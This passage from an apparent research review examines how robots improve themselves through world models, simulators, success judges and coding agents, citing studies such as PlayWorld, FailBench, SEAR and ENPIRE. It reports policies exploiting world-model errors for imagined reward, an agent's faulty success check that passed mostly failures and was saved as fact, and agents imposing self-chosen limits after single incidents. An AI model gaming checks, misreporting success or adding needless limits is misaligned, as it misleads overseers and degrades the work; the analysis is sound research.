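Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) saw this happen in *PlayWorld*. They tried to make their world model accurate by having a robot play. Given an image of the table, a vision-language model generated short tasks, such as "Slide the carrot near the beige container", and a VLA attempted them. Deliberately odd wording made the robot's behaviour more varied, so the recordings included slips, collisions and missed grasps. The arm could play unattended for up to eight hours, including overnight, and collected 30 hours of data in all.

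The resulting model was good at evaluating policies it hadn't trained on. Yin and colleagues tested 18 policies, each in 20 real trials and 50 simulated by the model, and the two sets of success rates had a correlation of 0.88. They then took policies trained on only 5 to 10 demonstrations and trained them further inside the model on two tasks. They report that real success improved by up to 65%, based on 20 hardware trials of each saved version. When the policy practised in a world model trained on demonstrations instead, it exploited failures that the model had depicted as successes, and real success fell.

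Yin and colleagues report that even with the better model, scores inside the model could go on rising during prolonged training while success on the real robot declined. Small errors in depth, contact or response to commands lead the model to count some attempts as successes that would fail on the real robot, and the policy gradually specialises in them. The effect was strongest when the policy kept returning to a few imagined situations with high rewards. The paper gives no figures for the decline, so it does not show how soon the two scores diverge.

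But exploiting the model's errors doesn't always ruin a policy. In several runs with the weaker models, the policy learned actions that made no sense in reality but earned high imagined rewards, and it often still worked well on the robot. Yin and colleagues suspect that the policy took these actions only in situations that never occur on a real table, while the useful part of its training carried over. If so, imagined reward can rise in the same way whether the policy is exploiting errors or making real progress, and researchers can tell which only by testing it on the robot.

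They recommend stopping training when performance in real trials stops improving, which requires regular access to hardware. They also recommend penalising the policy for moving too far from its pretrained version.

### Better predictions do not guarantee better training data

Prediction errors can also do harm when the policy isn't practising inside the world model, because researchers use these models to generate recordings for ordinary imitation. *DexTouch-WM* (Qin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a world model that predicts both camera images and touch. People handled objects while wearing gloves with pressure sensors, and the robot's hand had the same sensors. Adding 100 hours of human data to five hours of robot data improved the model's predictions for the robot. A measure of contact prediction, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.55 to 0.71.

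The team then adapted this model to four new tasks, training one version on 200 robot recordings and another on 100 robot recordings and 100 human ones. Each version supplied imagined data for three different policies, replacing half of their 200 real recordings. The table shows the average score on the physical robot, where 1 means full completion of all four tasks.

| Policy | 200 real recordings | 100 real, 100 imagined by the robot-data version | 100 real, 100 imagined by the mixed-data version |
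|---|---|---|---|
| FTP-1 | 0.731 | 0.688 | 0.694 |
| π0.5 | 0.625 | 0.563 | 0.494 |
| X-VLA | 0.500 | 0.506 | 0.400 |

All three policies did worse with data from the mixed version than with real recordings alone. X-VLA's whole decline came from one task, standing a bottle upright, where its score fell from 0.6 to zero. Its average score on the other three tasks rose.

The experiment shows that being good at ranking policies and being good at generating training data are different abilities. The mixed version's scores for the three policies agreed better with their real scores, with an average correlation of 0.84 compared with 0.65 for the robot-data version, but it was the worse source of training data for two of the three. Each correlation rests on only three policies, so the difference between the versions may be smaller than it looks. The experiment doesn't show that more accurate predictions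 caused the policies' lower scores, because the comparison is with real recordings and not with a less accurate world model. It also doesn't show that imagined data are useless, since no policy was trained on the 100 real recordings alone.

Any damage from the imagined recordings must come from the images and touch readings the model predicted, because the team took each recording's starting observation and actions from a real one. If the predicted images show a bottle leaning slightly less than it would in reality after a movement, the policy learns to pair that movement with an inaccurate image. Such a small error may hardly change a judgment about whether the bottle ends up standing, but it can ruin a movement that depends on precise timing.

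Both versions also overestimated performance. π0.5 averaged 0.63 on the robot, but 0.92 and 0.89 when Qin and colleagues ran it inside the two world models. Such a model may still rank policies correctly, but its scores can't be used to predict how often a robot will fail. Luo and colleagues note more generally that a more accurate predictor can still produce less useful training data, so they don't treat a component's accuracy as evidence of progress.

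### The case for physics simulators

Some researchers expect robots to practise mainly in traditional simulators instead. In the essay *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Kyle Vedder argues that the winning approach will be real-to-sim-to-real. This generally means using real-world data to set up a simulation, training the policy there by reinforcement learning, and then returning it to the robot.

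Vedder argues from the history of language models. They first learned by imitating text, which made them fluent but unreliable, because imitation rewards confident guessing over admitting ignorance and doesn't force a model to learn what causes what. Reinforcement learning helped because it scored whole attempts by their outcomes, and most training computation now goes into it. Vedder thinks robot learning is still at the imitation stage. Its policies are capable but unreliable, and having people correct the robot on every new task until it is reliable would take too much work.

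The analogy supports reinforcement learning more strongly than it supports simulators. A language model that practises arithmetic has its answers checked exactly and later does arithmetic under the same rules, whereas a robot that practises in a simulator later works in a world whose rules are somewhat different. Someone who accepts Vedder's whole argument about imitation could still prefer practice on hardware, as in Recap, or in a learned world model, as in RISE.

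A physics simulator has other advantages over a learned model. Its rules for contact don't depend on which recordings a team collected, so it can represent a failure that no robot has yet had. Researchers can also change friction, weight and camera position at random between attempts. A movement that works only at one level of friction then fails too often, and the policy has to find one that works across the whole range. Yin and colleagues found a similar benefit from randomness in their video model's predictions, but a video model has no separate setting for friction that researchers could adjust.

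However, it is hard to build an accurate physics simulation of a backpack full of clothes, and learned models have the most to offer with deformable objects. Policies can exploit errors in physics simulators too, such as one that lets two objects pass slightly through each other. A direct test would train the same policy in a physics simulator and in a learned world model, both built from the same real recordings, and compare the results on hardware. The main experiments in RISE, VLAW and PlayWorld compare learned world models with other training methods or with each other, so Vedder's forecast remains unresolved.

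### Simulators that wait for the robot

Many simulators move forward only when the controlling program sends the next action. If a policy takes ten seconds to choose a movement, the simulated world stands still while it does. This is convenient for research, but it hides the delays of large, slow models. These delays matter more now that general-purpose models are starting to control robots. According to Vedder, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can control robots on basic tasks without being trained on those particular tasks.

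Suppose a task takes 60 one-second movements, and the model computes for 20 seconds before each one. A simulator that pauses while the model computes will record one minute of motion, but the real robot would take 21 minutes. If the object is a mug on a table, the delay only makes the task slower. But a brick on a conveyor moving at 10 centimetres per second would travel two metres during each 20-second delay, and a person's hand moves much faster than that.

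Learned world models can also ignore the time a policy spends computing. RISE, for instance, predicts what follows an action from the observation the policy used to choose it, and its formula has no term for the time in between. Yin and colleagues list latency, the delay between sensing and acting, among the mismatches that make simulated policies fail on hardware. Brick sorting on a real conveyor is a good test partly because the belt keeps moving while the policy computes.

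To fix this, the simulated clock should keep running while the model computes, using delays measured on the computer that will control the robot. Tests that pause the clock should report total elapsed time as well as time in motion. Otherwise, a team could switch to a slower policy because it succeeds more often in simulation, and deploy a robot that performs worse.

### Does practice in a simulator count as physical evidence?

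The two reviews of October 2026 treat simulated experience differently. Zhou and colleagues require self-improvement in robots to be physically grounded, meaning that lasting changes must depend on what happened when the robot acted. They accept experience from a physics simulator as well as from the real world, so a robot arm that existed only in simulation could meet their definition. They note, however, that simulators reproduce contact only approximately. A learned world model may suggest changes or supply extra data, but a change based only on such a model doesn't count.

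Luo and colleagues do not make this distinction between kinds of simulation when they define the field. They include studies whose evidence or evaluation has some connection to physical action, and they label simulated results as simulated. They mainly want to know whether methods that work for software still work when faced with the difficulties of hardware. A typical simulator removes most of those difficulties, so success in simulation leaves that question largely unanswered.

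One reason to trust evidence from a physics simulator more than evidence from a world model is that people write the simulator's rules, so a robot can't make its progress look better by learning a model that overstates its success. A world model trained on the robot's attempts may share the robot's blind spots. In practice, though, the distinction is less clear. A video model fitted to real towels may predict a real towel better than hand-written equations do. VLAW's world model learns from new hardware attempts in every round, so the changes it leads to are based partly on real attempts.

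For most purposes, where a robot was tested matters more than where it was trained. RISE trained its policies largely on imagined images, but its evidence that they improved comes from tests with real bricks, backpacks and boxes. When training and testing both take place in a simulator, the results support only the narrower claim that the learning procedure works under that simulator's rules.

This narrower claim may still be the practical starting point for studying recursive self-improvement, because showing that gains grow over many rounds requires long series of matched learners, which would take months on a real robot. A workable compromise is to run every round in simulation and test only a few versions on hardware. Testing the first, middle and last versions with 100 trials each, for example, would take 300 real attempts. If the real scores rise along with the simulated ones, the simulated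 series becomes much more credible. If the simulated scores keep rising after the middle version but the real ones don't, the later rounds probably improved performance only in the simulator.

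## What limits the improvement?

A robot can stop improving for several reasons, and a flat learning curve doesn't show which one applies. The robot may be recording more of what it already does well, its data may lack examples of recovering from mistakes, or it may be exploiting errors in a world model. Practice can also stall because the success judge mislabels attempts, because new training erases old skills, or because another round would improve the robot too little to justify the resources. Each cause needs a different remedy, and trying the wrong one wastes robot time.

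### Failures that pass as successes

Suppose a success judge passes 90% of a robot's successful attempts and, by mistake, 10% of its failures. If the robot succeeds in a share p of its attempts, failures make up this share of the accepted rollouts:

0.1(1 − p) / [0.9p + 0.1(1 − p)]

A judge that accepts 90% of successes and 10% of failures lets a far larger share of failures into the training data on hard tasks than on easy ones. If the robot succeeds 30% of the time, 100 attempts yield 27 accepted successes and 7 accepted failures, so about 21% of the new training data show a failure. That share rises to 68% if the robot succeeds only 5% of the time and falls to about 1% if it succeeds 90% of the time.

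The judge's random mistakes do less lasting damage than its systematic ones. In the earlier model of filtered imitation, if every strategy either always works or never does, a judge that errs at random is nine times as likely to pass a success as a failure. Each round then multiplies the odds of success by nine, so a robot that starts with a 5% success rate reaches 32% after one round, 81% after two and 97% after three. But if the judge always passes one kind of failure, such as the wedged mug, and still rejects one good grasp in ten, every round makes wedging more common relative to grasping, and collecting more attempts doesn't help.

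Vision-language models, which many systems now use as judges, make systematic mistakes. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 of them on 2,197 recorded robot attempts from 14 public sources. Each model received the instruction and the images and judged whether the attempt had succeeded. The score is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a model labels correctly. Guessing scores 0.5, and the judge in the example above would score 0.9.

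The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77. Models did well when the outcome depended on which object had moved, but performed close to chance when it depended on whether two parts had made contact. On assembly tasks with tight contact, none scored above 0.60. If a robot succeeds 30% of the time and a judge with a score of 0.60 is equally accurate on successes and failures, 61% of the rollouts the judge accepts are failures, compared with 70% of all rollouts. Navasardyan and colleagues also found a bias towards answering "success" when the images were unclear, although they read the detailed reasoning of only one model, Gemma-4-31B.

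The remedies tested helped little. The five models that other teams trained specifically to detect robot failures did worse than every general-purpose model except the smallest. A majority vote of the three best models scored 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best model alone. Cropping the images to the region that determines the outcome raised Gemini's score by 2.3 points. It corrected 223 verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong.

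A camera may not show whether a plug is fully seated. Four of the sources also recorded force or sound, but the models did not receive those recordings. A judge with touch sensing might therefore do much better. Gemini 3 Flash dates from 2025, and newer models may also score higher. For now, a classifier trained for a single task, as in HIL-SERL, is the safer choice, although each new task needs its own labelled examples.

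### A wrong verdict saved as a fact

A faulty judge does further harm when the robot relies on it to decide when to stop trying. *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied language-model agents that improve robots by writing control programs, testing them, and saving useful code and notes in a library for later tasks. In one simulated experiment, the agents had to invent their own practice tasks and success checks.

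In one run, an agent using Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 wrote a check for whether the robot had placed an object correctly and calibrated it on 16 attempts. Only three of these were failures, and nothing had moved in any of them, so the agent had no example of the robot moving an object and still failing. The check later passed 699 attempts, and 91% of those passes were wrong. Because a pass ended the attempt, 637 attempts stopped without another try at the grasp. The agent saved the verdict in its notes as a fact, which carried over to every later session.

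This run ended with a success rate of 4.6%. Two runs with the same set-up but without the check reached 15.5% and 23.6%. Runs with identical set-ups in SEAR often had very different final scores, so three runs can't show how much of the low score the check caused. The count of wrong verdicts doesn't depend on that comparison. A judge doesn't have to be extremely inaccurate to produce such a count. If the robot succeeds 5% of the time, a judge that passes 90% of successes and about half of the failures will be wrong about 91% of what it passes.

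Untested lessons also held back the agents on a real two-armed robot. Wang and colleagues examined all 116 trials that failed or only partly succeeded. In 87 of them, the program stopped at a limit, rule or movement that the agent had chosen itself, typically after a single incident in practice. One agent had limited the robot's reach to 0.49 metres, although tilting the gripper by 15 degrees would have extended it to 0.56 metres. Retesting saved lessons from time to time could help, but every retest takes trials away from learning something new.

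### When the judge falls behind the robot

A judge can become less accurate as the policy improves, even if the judge itself doesn't change. Suppose 100 early attempts consist of 30 good grasps, 65 misses, and 5 grasps that lift the object but crush it. A judge that only checks whether the object left the table catches 65 of the 70 failures. If the next policy copies the 35 accepted attempts, about 86% of its grasps will be good and 14% will crush the object. The judge will report 100% success, because the new policy no longer misses and misses were the only failures the judge could detect.

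Luo and colleagues use a similar example, in which a stronger policy lifts the object faster but squeezes it too hard. The real robot in SEAR squeezed a banana this way.

Tan, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *FIERCE*, tested whether it helps to keep updating the judge. They use reinforcement learning to train a small policy, guided by an evaluator that estimates how far the task has progressed and how likely it is to fail. The risk of failure is

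f = P(failure | history, proposed action, time left; current policy)

By this definition, the correct estimate changes whenever the policy changes. Tilting a peg slightly may be dangerous under an early policy that then jams it, but harmless under a later one that can straighten it. An outdated evaluator can therefore penalise movements that have become safe, or miss new kinds of failure.

In each round, the robot collects new attempts and the team updates the evaluator on them. The team then freezes the evaluator, rescores the stored experience with it, and trains the policy. Freezing keeps the standard constant while the policy trains, and rescoring makes old and new data comparable.

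After 300 practice attempts on a real Franka arm, the policy fitted a peg into a hole 91% of the time and stacked cups 93% of the time. When the team stopped updating the evaluator after its initial adaptation to the task, the rates were 83% and 89%. These lower rates fit the explanation, but each figure comes from one training run with a single random seed, and the paper doesn't fully document the number of test trials. Even if each figure came from 100 trials, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the peg task's about one time in ten.

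The experiment also tested a milder problem than the one with the crushed object. In both versions, an independent check determined whether each attempt succeeded. An outdated evaluator could therefore give poor guidance during an attempt, but it couldn't cause a failure to be counted as a success.

Luo and colleagues warn that a judge retrained on examples it selected itself can reproduce its blind spots, and that one retrained only on recent failures can lose the ability to recognise older ones. They recommend keeping a fixed set of verified outcomes that covers both, and asking for human or physical checks in selected cases. In the crushing example, retraining on the judge's own labels would not help, because every crushed object is labelled "success" until somebody looks at it.

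### Is this like a model training on its own output?

Generative models, which produce text or images, can deteriorate when trained on their own output. Luo and colleagues cite Shumailov and colleagues (2024) for the finding that repeated training of this kind, without enough real data, can gradually remove rare cases. Each generation learns from a finite sample, so cases missing from that sample become less likely in the next one and may eventually disappear.

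A robot that trains on its own attempts resembles a language model that trains on its own text, but only part of each recording is the robot's own output. The policy chooses the commands, while physical properties such as a mug's weight and a table's friction help determine what happens next. If the mug slips, the cameras record it whether or not a model predicted it. The language model's text contains no such evidence about the world unless somebody checks it.

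Success labels also add new information, and how much they add depends on the judge's accuracy. If half of all attempts succeed, a perfect label carries one bit, while a label from a judge that is equally accurate on successes and failures carries about 0.22 bits at 77% accuracy and only 0.03 bits at 60%. On contact-heavy assembly, a robot that learns only from such labels gets very little information from each attempt, even though the attempts are real.

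The analogy fits imagined practice better, because learned models supply both the actions and the outcomes. It would help explain why performance in RISE collapsed with a smaller share of real recordings. It also partly fits filtered imitation on hardware, which can lose rare strategies even though every recording is genuine. Real attempts protect a robot against learning false things about the world, but they don't by themselves keep its range of movements from shrinking.

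### New skills that erase old ones

A policy uses the same network weights for many skills, so training on a new task can overwrite an old skill. The same can happen within a single task. If a robot spends a week practising with mugs whose handles point right, it may get worse with mugs whose handles point left.

According to Luo and colleagues, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in simulation that large pretrained VLAs forget far less than small policies trained from scratch. Replaying stored examples sometimes eliminated forgetting. Skills that appeared lost returned quickly with further training, which suggests that the network had retained much of what it needed. It is less certain that VLAs would forget as little over many rounds of training on real robots.

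For small policies, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CIDER*, provide good evidence on hardware. They taught one policy six tasks in sequence, including inserting a plug, hanging up a toothbrush and closing a phone box. Before each new task, they froze a copy of the current policy as a teacher. Training then alternated between two kinds of update. One was reinforcement learning on the new task, with human corrections. The other pulled the policy towards the teacher's actions in stored observations from the earlier tasks, by minimising

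loss = average over earlier tasks of KL(policy ‖ teacher)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one network's probability distribution over possible actions differs from the other's. The policy can therefore change its weights freely as long as it still acts as before in the old situations.

After training on all six tasks, the policy succeeded in all 100 trials of each task, and each new task had taken only 10 to 20 minutes of practice. With every other method Li and colleagues tried, the policy forgot at least one task. Keeping old recordings in the replay buffer helped only slightly. CIDER instead trains the value network only on the current task and uses the old recordings only for the situations in which the policy should still match the teacher.

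Attempts at each task lasted at most 20 seconds, and people reset every scene. The tasks also look different from one another, which probably makes it easy for the policy to tell from the images which skill to use. A frozen teacher preserves old mistakes along with old skills, so the method prevents performance on earlier tasks from declining but doesn't improve it.

The number of trials needed to check for forgetting grows roughly with the square of the number of tasks. Li and colleagues tested the policy after each stage on every task so far, which makes 1 + 2 + … + 6 = 21 tests. At 100 trials per test, that is 2,100 trials for one method. At the same rate, a sequence of 20 tasks would need 210 tests and 21,000 trials.

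### Parts that no longer fit together

A robot can lose a skill even if the network that learned it hasn't changed. Policies typically output numbers on a standard scale, such as −1 to 1, which other software converts into movements. The conversion is based on the range of movements in the training data. Suppose the first task involved movements of up to 5 centimetres in either direction, so an output of 0.5 meant 2.5 centimetres. If a new task has movements of up to 10 centimetres and the team recalculates the scale, the same output now means 5 centimetres. The policy still produces the right numbers for the first task under the old scale, but the arm moves twice as far as it should.

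*FAN* (2026) addresses this by setting the scale once, before the robot learns new tasks. People list the kinds of manipulation they expect, divide each into phases wherever contact changes, and work out the range of movement it needs. The method then takes the 1st and 99th percentiles of the movements in a calibration set based on this list, and keeps them fixed for both old and new data. According to Luo and colleagues' summary, *FAN* found that a shifted scale can make a robot lose skills it had already learned. The method depends on people predicting the range correctly, and a scale wide enough for every future task would squeeze fine movements into a small part of it.

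Moving a camera can have a similar effect. In simulated tests by Wang and colleagues, the agents' programs kept a 90% success rate under seven hardware faults that left the main camera in place. When the camera moved, success fell to 9%, because the programs converted image positions into arm positions using the old viewpoint. A VLA trained on attempts by such programs still succeeded 69% of the time.

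Even a successful repair can expose or create a problem elsewhere. Suppose a robot finds the mug in 90% of attempts, grasps it in 50% of those, and places it correctly in 80% of the remainder. Overall success is then

0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 36%

If practice raises the grasping rate to 95%, overall success rises to 68%. Perfect grasping would then add less than 4 points, while perfect placing would add 17. If the robot keeps practising grasps, it will appear to have reached a plateau. The change in grasping may also make the next step harder. If the robot now grips the mug lower, and this reduces the placing rate from 80% to 60%, overall success falls to 51%.

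SEAR contains a likely example. Wang and colleagues saved successive versions of a program that an agent developed during its own practice and tested them on the same 44 simulated tasks. Between the first and last versions, success rose from 15.5% to 31.6%, and grasp failures fell from 58% to 29% of attempts. If these figures all describe the same attempts, other failures rose from 26.5% to 39.4%, so about 16 points of the 29-point drop in grasp failures became successes and 13 became other kinds of failure.

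The remedy is to retest the whole system after each repair and then work on whichever part now limits it. In SILVR, for example, that part was a frozen action translator, which held back the improved video model. Testing only the repaired part can be misleading. Luo and colleagues describe a simulated study by a different Wang (2026) in which an agent revised a robot's skills for 123 rounds. The changes kept passing their tests, but the robot never completed the target task, partly because its perception system could not represent a spatial relation the task required.

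### What another round costs

Another round requires resetting the scene, which the robot can learn to do as a second task. Luo and colleagues cite *Leave No Trace* (Eysenbach and colleagues, 2018) as showing that resetting is itself a skill and determines which experiments remain possible. They report that *MEDAL++* (Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which trains a reset policy alongside the task policy, needed people only for occasional resets.

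A robot that resets its own scenes also determines what it practises on, so its practice scores can overstate how well it will do in a test. In SEAR's task of pushing a T-shaped block into position, only 10 of Opus 5's 64 practice starts required turning the block by more than 90 degrees. In the final test, where a person set the scenes, 6 of 10 did. A robot that succeeded in 20% of the starts requiring these larger turns and 95% of the others would score 83% in that practice and 50% in that test. Across SEAR's real tasks, six practice runs ended with ten successes in a row, but only one of the resulting programs succeeded in all ten test scenes. People can prevent this mismatch by setting up some of the practice scenes themselves, but that requires more supervision.

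Practice also wears out hardware. Wang and colleagues found their robot had worn through its gripper pads. Supervision is easy to leave out when counting the work that training takes. FIERCE's 300 attempts per task, for example, don't include resets, human interventions, evaluation, or the work of adapting the evaluator.

Robots also spend much of their time waiting. The median SEAR trial took 12.8 minutes of robot time when a language model chose each command, compared with 3.8 minutes for a finished program. Luo and colleagues describe an evaluation of GPT-6 Astra by Cai and colleagues (2026) in which a humanoid robot spent about 90% of each run waiting for the model.

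Adding robots shortens the wait for results but can increase the total robot time used. In *ENPIRE* (2026), software agents run robot experiments. Luo and colleagues report that going from one robot to eight cut the time needed to learn a pushing task from about five hours to two, but raised total robot time from about 5 hours to 16.

Tools such as a reset policy cost robot time to build but can save time on later tasks. Luo and colleagues give a condition for when this is worthwhile. Let C₀ be the set-up cost, sᵢ the saving from the i-th use, and mᵢ the upkeep for that use. The tool pays for itself only if

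Σ (sᵢ − mᵢ) > C₀

before a change in the task, scene or robot makes it obsolete.

Suppose a reset policy takes 30 robot hours to train and test. On each later task, it saves 5 hours of waiting for a person but needs 1 hour of checks and recalibration, for a net saving of 4 hours. The policy therefore has to last eight tasks to save time overall. If a new gripper makes it useless after five, the team has used 30 hours to save 20. If wear raises the time for checks and recalibration to 3 hours per task, the policy has to last 16 tasks.

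The condition applies separately to each resource. A reset policy might quickly save more robot hours than it took to set up, but never save as much of the engineers' time as they spent on it. Savings also depend on how long learning takes without the tool. Luo and colleagues report that ACCRUE, a method that carries small trained networks from one task to the next, reduced real-robot training time on later tasks by 31% to 68.5%. If a task takes only 15 minutes to learn, as in CIDER, a 68.5% reduction saves about 10 minutes. A tool that took 30 hours to set up would have to be used on about 175 such tasks to save that much time.

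None of the studies that Luo and colleagues review estimates this condition, but it can apply to rounds of practice as well as to tools. Suppose a round takes 12 robot hours and each failure at work wastes 3 minutes. A first round that raises success by 15 percentage points saves those 12 hours after 1,600 attempts at work. A third round that adds only 4 points needs 6,000 attempts, and a change of mug or gripper before then could eliminate the gain.

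## Has any robot improved the way it learns?

Coding agents have rewritten the training code for real robots, and the new code produced better policies. Showing that a robot system has become better at rewriting training code is much harder, and nobody has done it yet.

Suppose the arm practises with the mug every night by filtered imitation. This changes its policy but not the recipe. If a coding agent then reads the logs, notices that most failures happen when the handle points right, and changes the recipe so that half of the attempts start that way, the system has changed how it learns. But if the agent needed ten hours of trials to find that change and needs another ten to find an equally good one, it hasn't become better at revising recipes. Recursion would begin if something it learned from the first change let it find the next one in five hours, or a better one in ten.

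Luo and colleagues call the component that revises the recipe the improver. They call what it knows about why earlier repairs worked repair knowledge.

### Two yardsticks

Each of the two reviews of October 2026 sets its own criteria for recursion. Zhou and colleagues describe a robot after k rounds as

Sₖ = (Θₖ, Hₖ, Φₖ, Dₖ)

Θ stands for the weights of the networks that run during a task. H is the harness, which is everything around those networks, such as prompts, memory, tools and control code. D is the store of experience. Φ is the improvement procedure, which adapts the harness, trains the networks and checks candidate changes. One round produces the next generation:

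(Θₖ₊₁, Hₖ₊₁, Φₖ₊₁) = Φₖ(Θₖ, Hₖ, Φₖ; Dₖ₊₁)

Φ appears twice on the right because the procedure makes the changes and is also one of the things it can change. Under a fixed recipe, Φₖ₊₁ = Φₖ in every round. Zhou and colleagues use this distinction to define six levels:

| Level | What the system changes and keeps without human edits | Where the gain appears |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | |
| L1 | Networks or harness | One task |
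| L2 | Networks or harness, and the improvement procedure | One task |
| L3 | Networks or harness | Several tasks |
| L4 | Networks or harness, and the improvement procedure | Several tasks |
| L5 | Networks or harness, and the improvement procedure, with independent evidence that later improvement becomes more effective | Several tasks |

For L5, the evaluator starts the old and the revised procedure from the same generation S, with the same experience and budget, and scores the systems they produce:

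J(Φₖ(S)) > J(Φₖ₋₁(S))

Comparing the old and revised learning procedures from the same starting point matters because raw gains shrink as a robot's success rate approaches 100%. Suppose the old procedure raises the success rate from 50% to 80%, and the revised one then raises it to 92%. The second gain is smaller, but the revision is still an improvement if the old procedure would have reached only 88% when starting from 80%.

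Luo and colleagues require two links. R1 holds if what the system retains from earlier improvements makes its next revision better. Let I be the improver, P the current learning procedure and K the repair knowledge. I(P; K) is then the procedure that the improver produces with the knowledge, and I(P) the one it produces without it. R1 can be written as

J(I(P; K)) > J(I(P))

R2 holds if the improver, once improved, helps to produce its own next improvement. One way to test this is to let the improved improver I₁ and the original I₀ each revise I₁, and to compare the procedures that the two resulting improvers go on to write:

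J([I₁(I₁)](P)) > J([I₀(I₁)](P))

The two criteria can give different results. A coding agent of constant ability might improve a robot's training code five times in a row, with each version performing better than the last across tasks. That would seem to satisfy Zhou and colleagues' inequality, but not R1, because nothing from the earlier revisions helped with the later ones. A third review, *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), uses a less demanding definition. It applies the term "mechanistic" recursive self-improvement when a system revises its own learning process, keeps the revision and uses it in later learning, even without proof that the revision helped.

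### ENPIRE: coding agents that edit the training code

In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) let coding agents rewrite training code on real hardware. The team, from NVIDIA, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley, built eight stations, each with two robot arms, a computer and its own agent.

People guide the first stage of work on a task by recording a few minutes of successes and failures and specifying how accurate and fast the scoring must be. An agent then writes a program that scores each attempt as 1 or 0. For inserting a pin into a 4-millimetre hole, the program combines the pin's alignment in the camera images, the gripper's height and an estimate of force. The height and force data provide evidence about contact that a judge using only images would lack.

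The agent also writes the reset programs, and people assess how well those programs work. Many resets return the robot to the start of the hardest phase, for example with the pin hovering over the hole. This saves robot time, but the success rate then covers only that phase. Safety limits restrict where the arms can move, and crossing one ends the attempt as a failure. The grippers have a force limit, so a bad contact makes them stall instead of pushing harder. In the next stage, the agents can use the resets, scoring and safety limits but can't change them.

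People then leave the improvement to the agents, which read research papers, choose a training method, edit the code, run it on the robots and keep the changes that raise the success rate. The agents have unrestricted internet access and need no approval for individual commands. They are told to aim for 100% success over 50 consecutive episodes and are encouraged to borrow one another's code.

The agents tried more than 80 ideas on pin insertion. Adding a term that keeps the policy close to the demonstrations during reinforcement learning raised the team's average best score by 10.8 percentage points. Halving the batch size added 0.9 points, and compensating for errors in the arm's controller added 1.3. These last two gains are hard to distinguish from luck, because even with 400 trials, the measured success rate of a policy that succeeds 95% of the time has a standard error of about 1.1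 points. A timeline on the project page for NVIDIA's *ENPIRE* shows a jump of 12.5 points labelled "Re-evaluate". If the label means that the agents tested existing policies again, repeating the measurement raised the score more than any change to the code did.

The instructions also let agents reuse trained networks and stored data from earlier ideas, so a later recipe may score higher partly because it started with more experience. The rising success curve alone therefore can't show that the recipe itself got better. Showing that would require training matched learners with the old and new code.

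### What 99% means, and what eight robots add

ENPIRE's headline result is a 99% success rate on tasks that include Push-T (pushing a T-shaped block onto a target), pin insertion and cutting a zip tie. A rollout counts as a success if the robot completes the task within eight tries. If the tries were independent, a policy that succeeded only 44% of the time on each would be good enough:

1 − 0.56⁸ ≈ 0.99

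The tries are not independent, because the robot continues after seeing how the previous one failed. The first-try rate could therefore be above or below 44%. Xiao, Xie and colleagues argue that recovering from a failure is part of dexterity, which is reasonable when the robot can try again, as it can with a pin. The first-try rate matters more for a movement that might break a part or hit a person.

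Push-T was much harder on a real robot than in simulation. In simulation, all three agents solved the task by writing control programs. Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Opus 4.7 reached 95% within about two hours, and Kimi Code with Kimi K2.6 took twice as long. On the real robot, two of the three failed. Xiao, Xie and colleagues attribute the failures to friction, contact and robot dynamics that vary between trials and machines, which makes it hard for an agent to tell whether a change to its program helped.

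Using eight robot stations instead of one cut the time needed to find a policy for near-perfect pin insertion from more than 1.5 hours to about 40 minutes, but total station time rose from about 1.5 hours to more than 5. The stations were also idle for a larger share of that time because the agents spent longer reading one another's work. The number of tokens (the units of text a language model reads and writes) needed to find a successful policy rose much faster than the search time fell. In Push-T, the search also took less time with more robots, but total robot time roughly tripled.

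The experiment most relevant to recursion came after pin insertion. The agents summarized how their training recipe had evolved, and the team gave only this summary, without the earlier recordings or trained networks, to agents starting on a new task, seating a graphics card in its slot. The new agents reached a high success rate. The notes come close to repair knowledge because they are about how to train rather than how to move. But the paper's main account doesn't compare these agents with others that started without the notes, so it can't show how much the notes helped.

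People chose the tasks, wrote the goal, and supplied the hardware, the vision and planning tools, and the initial training code. That code included the reinforcement learning system from PLD, the earlier method that trains a small corrective network on top of a frozen VLA. According to the paper, five people operated the fleet, so even a training loop without human input needed staff. On Zhou and colleagues' scale, ENPIRE seems to be L2, since the agents revised the training procedure for one task at a time. The graphics card experiment points towards L4.

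### FIND: choosing what to practise

A robot can also choose what to practice without changing its training recipe. *Find Something You Can't Do* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced FIND, which selects tasks that a VLA does badly. FIND chooses from a library of eight tasks that people wrote, so it doesn't discover tasks as the title suggests. It also assumes that the VLA already has some competence at these tasks.

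The tasks come in reversible pairs, such as opening and closing a drawer, so the end of one attempt can serve as the start of another. A vision-language model looks at the table and identifies which tasks are possible. FIND then gives each of these a weight based on its success rate p̂ over the last 20 attempts:

w = max(ε, 1 − p̂)

The small constant ε keeps the robot practising tasks it has mastered. If the robot succeeds in 90% of attempts at stacking cubes and 30% at hanging the mug, the weights are 0.1 and 0.7. When only those two tasks are possible, it practises hanging the mug seven times out of eight.

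As in PLD, a small network learns to correct a frozen VLA. Over five runs, average success rose from 55% to 71.9%. People scored 20 trials per task in each run, and the system didn't train on the results. Improvement was much slower without the rule that favours weak tasks.

The vision-language model also judged whether each practice attempt succeeded by comparing images from before and after it. In a test, GPT-5.6 Terra's judgments matched human labels on all 100 image pairs. That is far better than such models did on *FailBench*, probably because FIND's tasks end in clearly visible changes and the model is also given an image of the table from before the attempt.

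In one representative six-hour run of 456 attempts, people had to rearrange the scene 30 times, or about once every 12 minutes. In 21 of those cases, an object had landed in an awkward position. The longest stretch without help was 48 minutes.

FIND changes what it practises as the policy improves, but it never changes the judge, the training method or the rule for choosing what to practise. Its gains cover several tasks, so FIND fits L3 better than L4.

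### RoboArchitect: new control software around a frozen policy

In *RoboArchitect* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5 rewrites the harness around the robot policies without changing the policies themselves. It starts with a harness that only passes on the policy's actions. Claude examines recordings of failed attempts, proposes a revision, and keeps it only if success rises on the practice episodes. The loop runs at most five times.

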